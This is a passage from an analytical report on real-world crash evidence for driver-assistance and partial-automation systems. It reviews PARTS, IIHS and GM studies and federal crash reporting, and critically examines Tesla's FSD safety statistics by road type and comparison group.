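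A high score is thus reasonable evidence that a manufacturer has dealt with some forms of foreseeable misuse. It is weak evidence of the system's error rate, so it cannot show which of two cars is safer overall. The Model S, which earned nearly full marks for assistance and backup, might well crash less often than a car with a better grade.

### Warnings that annoy drivers

If the deadlines are too long to catch many hazards, shortening them is an obvious remedy. The main objection is that frequent warnings irritate drivers, who may then switch the system off or look for ways to fool it. Carmakers have a commercial interest in this argument, but others raise similar concerns. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, written for car buyers, notes that a system that reacts too aggressively can be a distraction.

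Some evidence supports this. Many of the cars checked at dealerships had their lane-departure warning switched off. Autopilot's reminders often came when a hand was already on the wheel, and people tend to stop heeding an alarm that is so often wrong. But most owners the IIHS surveyed found attention reminders helpful.

Euro NCAP has partly accommodated the objection. A manufacturer may delay distraction warnings by up to half when assistance is on, as in the 4.5-second example, but must keep the stricter timing of manual driving where attention is critical, such as in complex traffic. The sound that signals a reduction in assistance must not startle or annoy the driver. In making these concessions, Euro NCAP assumes that a lapse is less dangerous while the car is steering. That is plausible, but Reagan and colleagues cautioned that it is unproven.

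The same protocol requires monitoring to turn back on when the driver starts the automation, so an owner who finds it irritating and doesn't cheat can avoid it only by driving manually. If partial automation prevents no crashes, as the IIHS suspects, that owner loses only some comfort, and regulators can reasonably be strict. But if Tesla is right that it prevents many, warnings that push people back to manual driving could lead to more deaths. How strict a safeguard should be therefore depends partly on the crash record.

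## Crash and insurance records studied by independent researchers

Independent researchers rarely know whether a driver was using the automation when a car crashed. But manufacturers can tell them which features each car was built with, and researchers can use the vehicle identification number to match that information to police reports and insurance claims. They can then compare cars of the same model with and without a feature. This comparison measures the effect of having the feature in the car, whether or not the driver had it on.

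The comparison also needs a measure of exposure. Insurance studies count claims per year of cover. Other studies estimate miles from odometer readings, or compare the crashes a feature targets with crashes it should not affect. Suppose that cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead 500 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. Getting hit from behind depends mostly on how much people drive and in what traffic, so the equal counts suggest similar exposure, and the feature seems to halve the crashes it targets. The estimate will be wrong if the feature also changes how often cars get hit from behind, for example by making them brake suddenly.

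Buyers differ as well. In the Nissan data that Cicchino analysed, drivers under 25 ran into the vehicle ahead about 2.5 times as often per mile as those aged 25 to 64, while drivers aged 65 and older did so half as often as that middle group. A feature that appealed mainly to older buyers would look protective even if it did nothing. Researchers adjust for age, sex, state and model year, but they have no record of how cautious a person is.

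### Emergency braking as a benchmark

The largest study of this kind comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for the non-profit MITRE Corporation to analyse. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it.

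The carmakers have votes in the partnership, so it is not fully independent, but other methods give nearly the same result. Cicchino's figure for the Nissan, on motorways alone, was also 49 percent. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used the miles each car had covered as its baseline, instead of comparison crashes. This gave a reduction of 50 percent, compared with 48 percent by the older method, according to *PARTS*, NHTSA's page on the partnership. Rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries fell by 55 percent, according to the same page.

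Other results are weaker. The estimated benefit of emergency braking rose from 46 percent in the oldest cars to 52 percent in the newest, but the analysts had to assume how newer cars without the feature would have performed, because almost every new car now has it. Braking for pedestrians cut frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9 percent, well below the 27 percent that Mueller cites for pedestrian crashes.

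PARTS also found that cars with lane centring, lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance ran off the road less often than cars with none of these, but the reduction was small and varied with the speed limit. Nobody recorded whether the drivers had switched lane centring on.

### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

IIHS (2024) summarises two studies that its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), carried out in 2021. One covered Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, some of which had ProPILOT Assist. The other covered BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, some of which had a similar system called Driving Assistant Plus.

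Among the Rogues, forward-collision warning with emergency braking lowered claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 8 percent. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT brought no further reduction. Among the BMWs and Minis, warning and braking lowered these claims by 13 percent and claims for damage to the owner's own car by 7 percent. With adaptive cruise control as well, claims for damage to others were 25 percent lower. HLDI could not distinguish any additional effect of lane centring from chance.

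Better emergency braking may account for all of the extra gain from BMW's adaptive cruise control, so the gain may not be evidence for that half of partial automation. Cicchino later found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar and worked at all speeds, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph on some models.

A reduction of 8 or 13 percent looks small beside the 49 percent from police reports because insurance claims cover every kind of collision, including scrapes in car parks. Any effect of partial automation would be diluted even more. Cicchino calculates that rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstate motorways made up only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021. A flawless system that drivers used half the time on those roads would prevent at most 3 percent of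 all crashes and an even smaller share of insurance claims, so HLDI would probably have found no effect even if partial automation worked well.

### Crashes on the roads where drivers use the systems

Cicchino therefore studied the same cars but counted only rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on motorways, where a benefit should appear. She used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She took mileage from odometer readings and combined it with insurance records of who drove the cars.

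The first results favour automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often, those that also had adaptive cruise control 54 percent less often, and those with ProPILOT 62 percent less often. Lane departures were 34 percent less common with ProPILOT and lane-departure prevention than with neither. (The IIHS announcement gives 44 percent, but the rate ratio in Cicchino's paper is 0.66.)

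Most of the fall in rear-end crashes came from emergency braking. To separate out the effect of partial automation, Cicchino compared cars that had it with cars that had only the matching crash-avoidance feature. The table gives incidence rate ratios, which are one group's crash rate divided by the other's. A ratio of 0.74 means 26 percent fewer crashes per mile. The range in brackets is the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data.

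| Cars with partial automation, compared with cars that had only crash-avoidance features | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The figures in the right-hand column led Cicchino not to credit ProPILOT with preventing crashes. Drivers seldom use such systems on local streets, and below 37 mph ProPILOT can centre the car only when it is following another vehicle. If the automation were preventing the crashes, its advantage should have been smaller on slow roads. It was larger, which suggests that these cars, or their buyers, were safer for some other reason.

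Better headlights are one possible explanation. On motorways after dark, Rogues with ProPILOT left their lane 43 percent less often than those with lane-departure prevention alone, a larger gap than in daylight. Nissan's marketing material showed that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two headlight packages. But earlier IIHS research linked headlights of that grade to only about 15 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes at night. Better headlights also do little to explain the gap in rear-end crashes, since the vehicle ahead has its own lights. The remaining possibility is that owners who paid extra for the optional system drive differently.

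The BMW data also suggest that differences between buyers matter. Cars whose headlights dipped automatically had 17 percent more lane departures than cars without this feature, a statistically significant increase that Cicchino had not expected. A feature that helps drivers see probably doesn't make them leave their lanes. If the buyers of one option can produce a spurious effect that large, an apparent 25 percent benefit from another option deserves some suspicion.

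Drivers may also use these systems too little to explain the drop in crashes. In an earlier trial that Cicchino cites, people with Volvo's Pilot Assist had it on for only 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for 20 percent of theirs, and those miles were as risky as the rest, a system that prevented every crash while switched on would lower motorway crashes by 20 percent, which is less than the observed 26 percent reduction in rear-end crashes.

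One serious objection is that Cicchino knew how many miles the cars covered but not on which roads. People who often drive on motorways have more reason to pay for ProPILOT, and their extra motorway miles would make the system look worse on motorways and better on local streets, which is the pattern in the table. If ordinary Rogues covered 26 percent of their miles on motorways, the American average for interstates, and Rogues with ProPILOT covered 35 percent, the reduction in rear-end crashes per motorway mile would be about 45 percent rather than 26 percent. Cicchino acknowledges the problem but can't resolve it with her data.

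### No evidence of benefit, or evidence of no benefit

Cicchino claims only "no evidence of benefit," which means that the study could not distinguish a benefit from chance or from differences between the cars. "Evidence of no benefit" is a stronger claim, and would require a result close to zero with a margin of error too narrow to include a worthwhile effect.

The interval for her BMW result runs from 0.68 to 1.17, so the data are consistent with anything from preventing nearly a third of lane departures to increasing them by a sixth. For the Rogue, dividing the motorway ratio by the ratio on slow roads roughly removes the influence of careful owners, assuming they are equally careful on both. For rear-end crashes this gives 1.3, with a plausible range from about 0.8 to 2.0, so the automation could have done anything from preventing a fifth of these crashes to doubling them.

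The results are uncertain because the study included few crashes. Rogues with ProPILOT had only 73 rear-end crashes and 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways in the whole study. If a system halves crashes while it is on and drivers use it for a fifth of their miles, their overall crash rate falls by 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need about 1,500 crashes among cars without the system and 1,350 among cars with it, if both groups drove the same distance.

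Harkey, the IIHS's president, went further than the study when he called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Nobody has shown that it has no effect on crashes. But a company that advertises a safety benefit should be able to demonstrate one, and nobody has done so for these cars. Critics also lack supporting crash data. If partial automation distracts drivers as badly as the worst results of the Volvo trial suggest, some rise in crashes might have appeared, but neither HLDI nor Cicchino found one.

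These were also early systems. The newest cars in the two studies date from 2019, and both systems required hands on the wheel. Cicchino warns that they do not represent what Nissan and BMW sell now, so current systems could do better or worse.

### Studies that record when the system was on

General Motors can tell when a driver is using Super Cruise because its cars send it data over a mobile connection. This data made possible *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022). GM paid for the study, and three of its five authors were GM employees.

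Researchers compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs that had the same crash-avoidance features but no Super Cruise. In 12 states they found 276 usable crashes on roads where the system works, 18 of which involved cars that had it. GM identified eight crashes of the types that Super Cruise might affect, and in one of them the driver had been using it around the time of the crash. Drivers had the system on for about 18 percent of their distance on these roads, so one or two of the eight crashes would be expected to happen with it on if it made no difference. With so few crashes, the true crash rate with Super Cruise on could be close to zero or five times the rate with it off.

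One model with the system had more sideswipes than expected. This was the closest result to a sign of harm, but it was the most extreme of six such comparisons and could easily be due to chance. Leslie and colleagues say that their result does not definitively show that the system has no effect.

A telematics study of Super Cruise owners, which Cicchino cites, found that hard braking was less common with the system on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This may mean the car keeps a better distance and avoids emergencies, but a driver who fails to notice a hazard does not brake hard either.

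Slides from a government and industry meeting held by SAE International (2022) report that GM's cars sent no automatic crash notifications in 1.7 million miles with Super Cruise on. The slides also put police-reported crashes at 0.2 per 100,000 miles. At that rate, three or four crashes would be expected in 1.7 million miles, or about one on motorways, where the crash rate is less than half the average. Only the more violent crashes trigger automatic notifications, so the absence of any is weak evidence of safety.

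The shortage of data is ending. GM says its customers had driven a billion miles with Super Cruise by April 2026, nearly half of them in the previous year. At the motorway rate, that distance would produce about 800 police-reported crashes. With a large comparison group, this would be enough to detect a difference of about 10 percent in crash rates, if GM matched the driving by road, traffic and weather. Later slides from SAE International list a study of 10,000 Super Cruise cars from the 2025 model year, including use on undivided roads.

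Other large projects still concentrate on crash-avoidance features. In May 2026 the University of Michigan's transportation institute described a study of these features, conducted with GM, that covered about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and was the eighth in a series (UMTRI, 2026). NHTSA's page now lists Tesla among the companies that have contributed data to PARTS, which could eventually let people who do not work for Tesla compare its cars with other makes. PARTS has said it may use telematics to record whether lane centring was on.

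### The federal crash reports

A different federal source does record whether automation was on. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. The 30-second rule stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact. It also brings in crashes the system did nothing to cause, such as when another driver rear-ends the car.

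A crash must be reported if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements for vehicles with Level 2 assisted driving* (2025) explains that until June 2025 a crash also had to be reported if a vehicle was towed away, but NHTSA then dropped that condition for Level 2 systems. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. A fall in reports after that date may therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. ETSC adds that the American requirements were still stronger than Europe's, because the EU had none for the Level 2 systems then on its market.

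One reason the reports are uneven, which the amendment did not address, is that a company has to report only the crashes it learns of. The NTSB found in 2026 that companies learn of them in very different ways. Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars automatically alerted the company to 83 percent of the crashes it reported. Ford's data connection does not transmit whether an airbag has inflated. Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an online forum and of another when the NTSB enquired about it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of such crashes.

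The crash counts should not be read as showing that Tesla's systems are about 70 times as dangerous as Ford's, because companies differ in how many miles their systems are used and what share of crashes they learn of. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A reports 2,000 crashes over 5 billion assisted miles and learns of 95 percent of its crashes, while company B reports 30 over 50 million miles and learns of 20 percent. If each reports every crash it learns of, B's true crash rate per mile is about seven times A's.

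| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported | 2,000 | 30 |
| Crashes that happened | About 2,100 | 150 |
| Assisted miles | 5 billion | 50 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.4 | 3 |

Company B has about seven times the crash rate of company A, although it reported far fewer crashes. Calculating the true rates requires knowing each company's miles driven and the share of crashes it learns about, but the reporting order doesn't require companies to report either figure.

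NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) warns that the crash counts are not adjusted for how many vehicles a company has or how far they travel, that access to crash data may affect what a company reports, and that one crash may appear several times. Some reports are incomplete or unverified. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the amendment to it did not meaningfully address underreporting.

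According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers started with 736 public-road crashes involving several companies' driverless cars and estimated that only 22 percent were serious enough for the police to record. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

The reports are still useful to investigators. If ten of them describe cars hitting stationary vehicles at night, NHTSA has grounds to examine the system, whatever the crash rate. But the reports can't show whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes, because there are no reports of the crashes it prevents.

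In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report miles driven with automation on. The NTSB closed that request in April 2026, classing the response as unacceptable, and replaced it with new recommendations (NTSB, 2026). The NTSB wants cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturer automatically of any crash that must be reported, and to record whether the automation was on. This would make crash counts more complete and easier to compare. But the new recommendations to NHTSA do not include mileage reporting, so for now a crash rate with the system on depends on what each manufacturer chooses to publish.

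## Tesla's own crash statistics and the objections to them

Tesla publishes its crash rate with FSD on in two places. The safety report on its website gives buyers the average distance between collisions. The European safety case gives regulators the number of collisions and miles on each type of road. Critics have mostly objected to the website report, and several of their objections do not apply to the European safety case.

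### The public safety report

Teslas report collisions automatically, whoever is at fault. Tesla classes a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, fires. It classes a collision as minor if none of these fires but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

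IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives Tesla's American figures as of July 2026. Teslas with FSD on had one major collision every 5.5 million miles and one minor collision every 1.6 million. Teslas driven manually with active safety (crash-avoidance) features had a major collision every 2.2 million miles and a minor one every 717,000. Cars with FSD on went 2.2 to 2.5 times as far between collisions.

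Tesla's advertising uses larger multiples. In the first edition of the report, in November 2025, Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions, based on 715 collisions in 3.6 billion miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). A year later it claimed nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla. The table shows how much the multiple depends on the comparison. It uses the February 2026 edition, as reported by Teslarati (2026) and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

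| Group | Miles per major collision | How many times as far FSD went |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.3 million | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| American average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 8.0 |

### Collisions by type of road

The European safety case covers 1.9 billion miles that North American customers drove with FSD on between January and October 2025. It includes only cars with Hardware 4, a version of Tesla's onboard computer that older cars lack. The table compares these miles with 25 billion miles in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within towns, and local access roads are mostly residential.

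| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Reduction in major collisions | Reduction in minor collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% | 52% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% | 59% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% | 52% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% | 48% |

These figures strongly support judging FSD by its record. Its users had 382 major collisions, but would have had about 750 if they had crashed at the manual rate on each type of road. If FSD caused the whole difference, it prevented about 370 airbag-level crashes in ten months, however well or badly drivers were watching. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it appears on every type of road.

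The trend also favours Tesla. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate of major collisions with FSD fell by 43 percent on urban collectors, while the manual rate there hardly changed. The FSD rate on highways rose by 17 percent, but that could easily be chance. FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times over the same period, with the largest proportional increases off highways. The system's advantage would probably have shrunk as use spread if it had come only from a few careful enthusiasts driving on easy roads.

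But annual averages can hide changes during the year. On local access roads, the collision rate with FSD was 0.24 per million miles in the first quarter of 2025, 0.64 in the second and 0.53 in the third. In October it was 1.16, slightly above the manual rate of 1.03. October's figure comes from only 15 collisions, and one odd result among four types of road is not surprising. Still, newer figures for these streets would be more useful than another average for all roads.

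### Why the type of road matters

FSD users covered 63.1 percent of their miles on highways, compared with 45.7 percent for manual drivers. Suppose that FSD has no effect on safety and that other roads have three times the crash rate of highways. If the highway rate is 1, the average rates are:

FSD: 0.631 × 1 + 0.369 × 3 = 1.74

manual: 0.457 × 1 + 0.543 × 3 = 2.09

The first is 17 percent lower than the second, so a system that had no effect on safety would look 17 percent safer only because people used it more on highways.

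In Tesla's data, non-highway roads have about 3.5 times the crash rate of highways and also differ among themselves, so the distortion is larger, at about 22 percent. With all roads combined, FSD shows 61 percent fewer major collisions than manual driving, which corresponds to the multiple of about 2.5 on Tesla's website. Comparing each type of road separately reduces this to 49 percent, a multiple of about 2.

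The same arithmetic can also make Tesla's record look worse. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent between the November 2025 and October 2026 editions, and argues that the system is becoming less safe. With the crash rate on other roads at three times the highway rate, that shift would raise the all-roads crash rate by 7 percent even if the software and the drivers stayed the same.

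### Emergency braking and other substitutes for crashes

The safety case also uses surrogate measures, which are events that happen more often than crashes and are supposed to predict them. Automatic emergency braking activated 73 to 84 percent less often with FSD than in manual driving, depending on the type of road. Hard braking fell by 58 percent on highways and 81 percent elsewhere. Tesla reasons that emergency braking activates only when a collision is imminent, so fewer activations mean fewer near misses.

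Counting emergency braking activations is reasonable, but Tesla's own collision figures show the limits of the measure. Activations fell most on local access roads, where major collisions fell least. One possible reason is that a car that brakes smoothly and early for ordinary traffic will seldom trigger emergency braking, even if it handles rarer hazards badly. And if FSD and emergency braking depend on the same cameras, both may miss the same object, and the car will then hit it without recording an activation.

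Horn use is even weaker evidence, because a driver who is not watching the traffic has less reason to press the horn. Drivers sounded it about a third as often with FSD as without it on highways, and a fifth as often elsewhere, which Tesla takes as a sign of calmer driving.

### European test drives and European customers

At first, Tesla's only European data came from its own test cars, which it says drove more than 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without any collision, major or minor, due to the system's performance. If a crash rate would produce *N* collisions on average over some distance, the chance of seeing none is *e*<sup>−*N*</sup>, which is 5 percent when *N* is 3. At 95 percent confidence, the test miles therefore rule out only rates above three collisions in 793,000 miles, or one per 264,000 miles. Another passage of the safety case gives the distance as 994,000 miles,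 which would change the limit to one per 331,000.

European customers driving their Teslas manually had a major or minor collision about every 850,000 miles. At that rate, the test cars would have had about one collision in 793,000 miles, with a 40 percent chance of none. A system three times as dangerous as manual driving could also have gone that distance without a collision. The test cars' drivers were also company testers whose job was to catch the system's mistakes.

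Tesla therefore also compared American FSD users with European manual drivers. The two groups had the same rate of major collisions on highways and nearly the same rate on local access roads. FSD users had 43 percent fewer on arterials and 16 percent fewer on urban collectors. European roads are safer in general, which puts FSD at a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, the American record does not directly show European regulators that FSD would be safer on motorways than Tesla owners there already are when driving manually.

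Customer data from Europe became available after the Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026. According to zecar, Tesla compared FSD with manual driving in Teslas that had active safety features on, counting only miles driven after each country approved the system. EVwire reported that up to 26 July, FSD users in five countries had no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles, while manual drivers had 88 in 266.8 million. On other roads, FSD users had six collisions in about 14.8 million miles.

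Tesla concluded from these figures that FSD was 8.5 times as safe on highways. But FSD had no collisions, so the multiple can't be calculated. At the manual rate, 26.0 million miles would produce 8.6 collisions, so Tesla seems to have treated zero as one. The result is still impressive, since a system with no effect would have about one chance in 5,000 of recording no collisions over that distance.

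This result, however, depends on a surprisingly high collision rate for manual driving. IT之家 describes the highway result as an absence of major collisions. If the 88 manual collisions were also major, manual drivers had one every 3.0 million miles, whereas the safety case gives one every 8.5 million for manual driving on European highways in 2025. The five countries may have busier motorways than Europe as a whole, or Tesla may have counted differently. At the safety case's rate, only about three collisions would be expected, and there would be a 5 percent chance of having none even if FSD were no safer than manual driving.

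The overall claim, that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving, also mixes types of road. Tesla's figure for non-highway roads was 2.8 times, which implies about 17 expected collisions there. Adding the 8.6 expected on highways brings the total to about 25. Six happened, which gives a multiple of about 4.2. With so few collisions, the true multiple could be from about 2 to 12.

*Slovenia approves FSD Supervised and becomes Europe's sixth country to approve FSD* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that by September the data covered 70,000 users and 102 million kilometres (63.4 million miles), and the overall multiple had fallen to 4.1. Chance could easily explain the fall from 5.2. These are still the most relevant figures for European roads, and they show an effect in the same direction as the American ones. But the average user had driven only about 900 miles with the system, too little to show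 what happens after months of trouble-free use.

### The comparison with the average American vehicle

Reuters (2026) focused on Tesla executives' claims about how many times safer its systems are. Its main finding was that Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags inflated with federal data on crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle, which are often milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. The result was about three times as safe, rather than the 10 times Tesla had claimed.

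The mismatch is even larger than the term "tow-away crash" suggests. Tesla says it divided the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. A car that was driven away from such a crash with a dented door therefore counts as having had a major collision.

Tesla replies that this federal source is the closest match available, because another covers mostly property-damage crashes and a third covers only fatal ones. It also points out that police never hear of many crashes, including an estimated 32 percent of those with injuries, which would make the American average look safer than it is. Reuters notes that the source Tesla used also identifies airbag crashes. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

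Benedetti's correction may go somewhat too far. If the same factor applied to the February 2026 figures, the average American vehicle would travel roughly 2.2 million miles between airbag crashes, the same as a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. That would be odd, since American vehicles are 12.8 years old on average and Teslas only 4.1. Part of the explanation may be that Tesla counts crashes that deploy other restraints as well as airbags, and that its cars report crashes that never reach the police.

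The difference in age is itself an objection. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he argues that a buyer needs to know whether a Tesla is safer with FSD on than off. He calculates that this comparison reduces Tesla's claimed safety advantage on highways to a factor of 1.8, before allowing for any other problem. He also recommends a similar analysis by the researcher Noah Goodall.

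The figures for minor collisions add little to the American comparison. Tesla had no national count of them, so it multiplied its estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. It split the national average between highways and other roads in a similar way. Any error in the original estimate carries over into all these numbers.

Tesla has nevertheless used the multiple to claim that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year in the United States. As Reuters points out, this assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle on the road, including motorcycles and freight trucks. It also treats a ratio of airbag crashes as if it were a ratio of deaths.

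None of these errors affects the main comparison in the European safety case, which applies the same definition to Teslas on both sides. Tesla calls this comparison within its fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, and says the American average only reinforces it. But the safety case also presents reductions of 71 to 90 percent against early Teslas without active safety features, which it describes as representative of the average vehicle. This second comparison again has the problem of old cars, and it includes only 189 major collisions in the older cars.

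### Crashes that the count may miss

Tesla's five-second rule, used both on the website and in the safety case, leaves out some crashes that NHTSA's 30-second rule would include. If a driver took over from FSD in a bad position, struggled for ten seconds and then crashed, Tesla would count that as manual driving. Koopman and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object to this. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control.

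The rule probably doesn't account for the whole advantage. To cancel the advantage, about 370 major collisions would have to fall between five and 30 seconds after the system switched off, nearly as many as the 382 that Tesla counted. That seems like a lot, but only Tesla can check. It could settle the question by publishing how many collisions happened within 10 and 30 seconds of the system switching off.

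Tesla's data can also miss the most violent crashes, which can destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Missing such crashes makes Teslas look too safe compared with the national average. It matters less when FSD is compared with manual driving in the same fleet, because manual crashes can destroy the equipment too. That comparison would be biased only if crashes with FSD were more likely to destroy it, for example because the car more often hit something without braking.

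The lack of any figure for deaths is harder to excuse. Tesla's automatic reports do not record whether anyone died, but the company must report deaths it knows of to NHTSA. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) found a record 236 crashes involving Autopilot or FSD in the reports to NHTSA for July 2026, four of them fatal.

Four fatal crashes show very little unless we know how many miles were driven. In early 2026 customers were driving about 20 million miles a day with FSD, or about 620 million a month. Ordinary driving would produce about seven deaths over that monthly distance, at the rate of one death per 89 million miles that Musk quoted in 2016. This comparison cannot show that FSD is safe, because the rate includes motorcycles and old cars, and companies don't learn of every death.

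### Easier miles and more careful drivers

Drivers decide when to switch FSD on. The Utah commuters used partial automation less in heavy traffic, roadworks and bad weather, and Koopman expects FSD users to do the same. FSD mileage may also leave out some difficult driving because the system itself switches off. Koopman cites reports of this happening in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

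Tesla's website doesn't adjust for this, and the safety case does so only by separating types of road. The safety case acknowledges that its fleet data do not account for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as "observational associations", not estimates of cause and effect. This is more careful than anything Tesla's executives have said about the figures.

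The table uses invented numbers to show how large the effect could be. "Hard" miles are those driven in rain, darkness or dense traffic. In every row, the system has no effect on safety.

| Share of hard miles, manual | Share of hard miles, FSD | Crash rate on hard miles compared with easy ones | Apparent reduction in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 3 times | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 3 times | 22% |
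| 50% | 10% | 5 times | 53% |

Only the extreme case in the last row produces a reduction as large as the 49 percent in Tesla's data, so driving conditions alone are an unlikely explanation. But people who pay for FSD may also be older or more careful than other Tesla owners. The FSD miles come only from Hardware 4 cars, while the manual miles come from every Tesla with active safety features. If three separate biases each lowered the measured FSD crash rate by 20 percent, a system with no safety benefit would look 49 percent safer.

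To limit differences between cars and owners, the safety case includes a study of lane changes in late 2025 that compared FSD with manual driving only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had FSD enabled. On highways, there were eight minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a 99 percent lower rate with FSD. On other roads, the rate was 95 percent lower. There were no major collisions during lane changes with FSD.

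This is Tesla's best answer to the objection that its owners differ, and the gap is too wide for such differences to explain much of it. The size of the gap also needs explaining, because minor collisions on highways fell by only 52 percent overall. Perhaps FSD is exceptionally good at changing lanes, which is plausible for a car that watches all sides at once. But people may also change lanes by hand in the tightest situations, such as a late merge into a queue. And if a driver took over halfway through a lane change, Tesla may have counted the collision as manual, unless it applied its five-second rule here too.

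The American data make it more likely than not that attentive use of FSD goes with fewer airbag-level crashes than manual driving in similar cars, but they do not establish how many fewer. Koopman judged from the website that "we can conclude nothing useful" and that a fair comparison might find FSD more dangerous. That was a fair assessment of the public report in November 2025, but it would be too harsh for the tables by road type.

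### Who can check the figures

Reuters contrasts Tesla with Waymo, which adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods where its robotaxis drive and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret. In the letter that Senator Markey's office published in June 2026, the two senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds details of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, claiming they are confidential business information.

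They asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also wanted all companies to disclose miles driven, types of road, operating conditions and the method behind any safety claim made publicly. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to requests for comment, Kirkham reported.

The European safety case is more open than this criticism suggests. It gives collisions and miles by quarter and road type, so an outsider can redo most of the calculations above. Tesla says it also spent several months validating the data with RDW, checking whether FSD was on in each collision, whether any collision appeared twice and whether the data matched the cars' own records. Such an audit can find miscounted crashes but cannot show whether the FSD miles were easier, because that requires the time, place and weather of each trip.

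Tesla also sent its public statistics to European regulators. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that a 2024 letter to RDW linked to them and that a slide presentation for the Swedish authorities included the claim about 32,000 lives. RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims. ETSC's spokesman, Dudley Curtis, suggested that Tesla "give the data to a university" and let a qualified researcher verify it. Tesla already holds the records, so this would be a modest step, and the company has much to gain if its claims are right.

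### A rate for the car and driver together

Even if an outside researcher did all this and confirmed that FSD halves major collisions, the result would describe the car and driver together. The rate of 0.38 major collisions per million miles on urban collectors could come from many dangerous errors that drivers nearly always catch, or from a few that they often miss.

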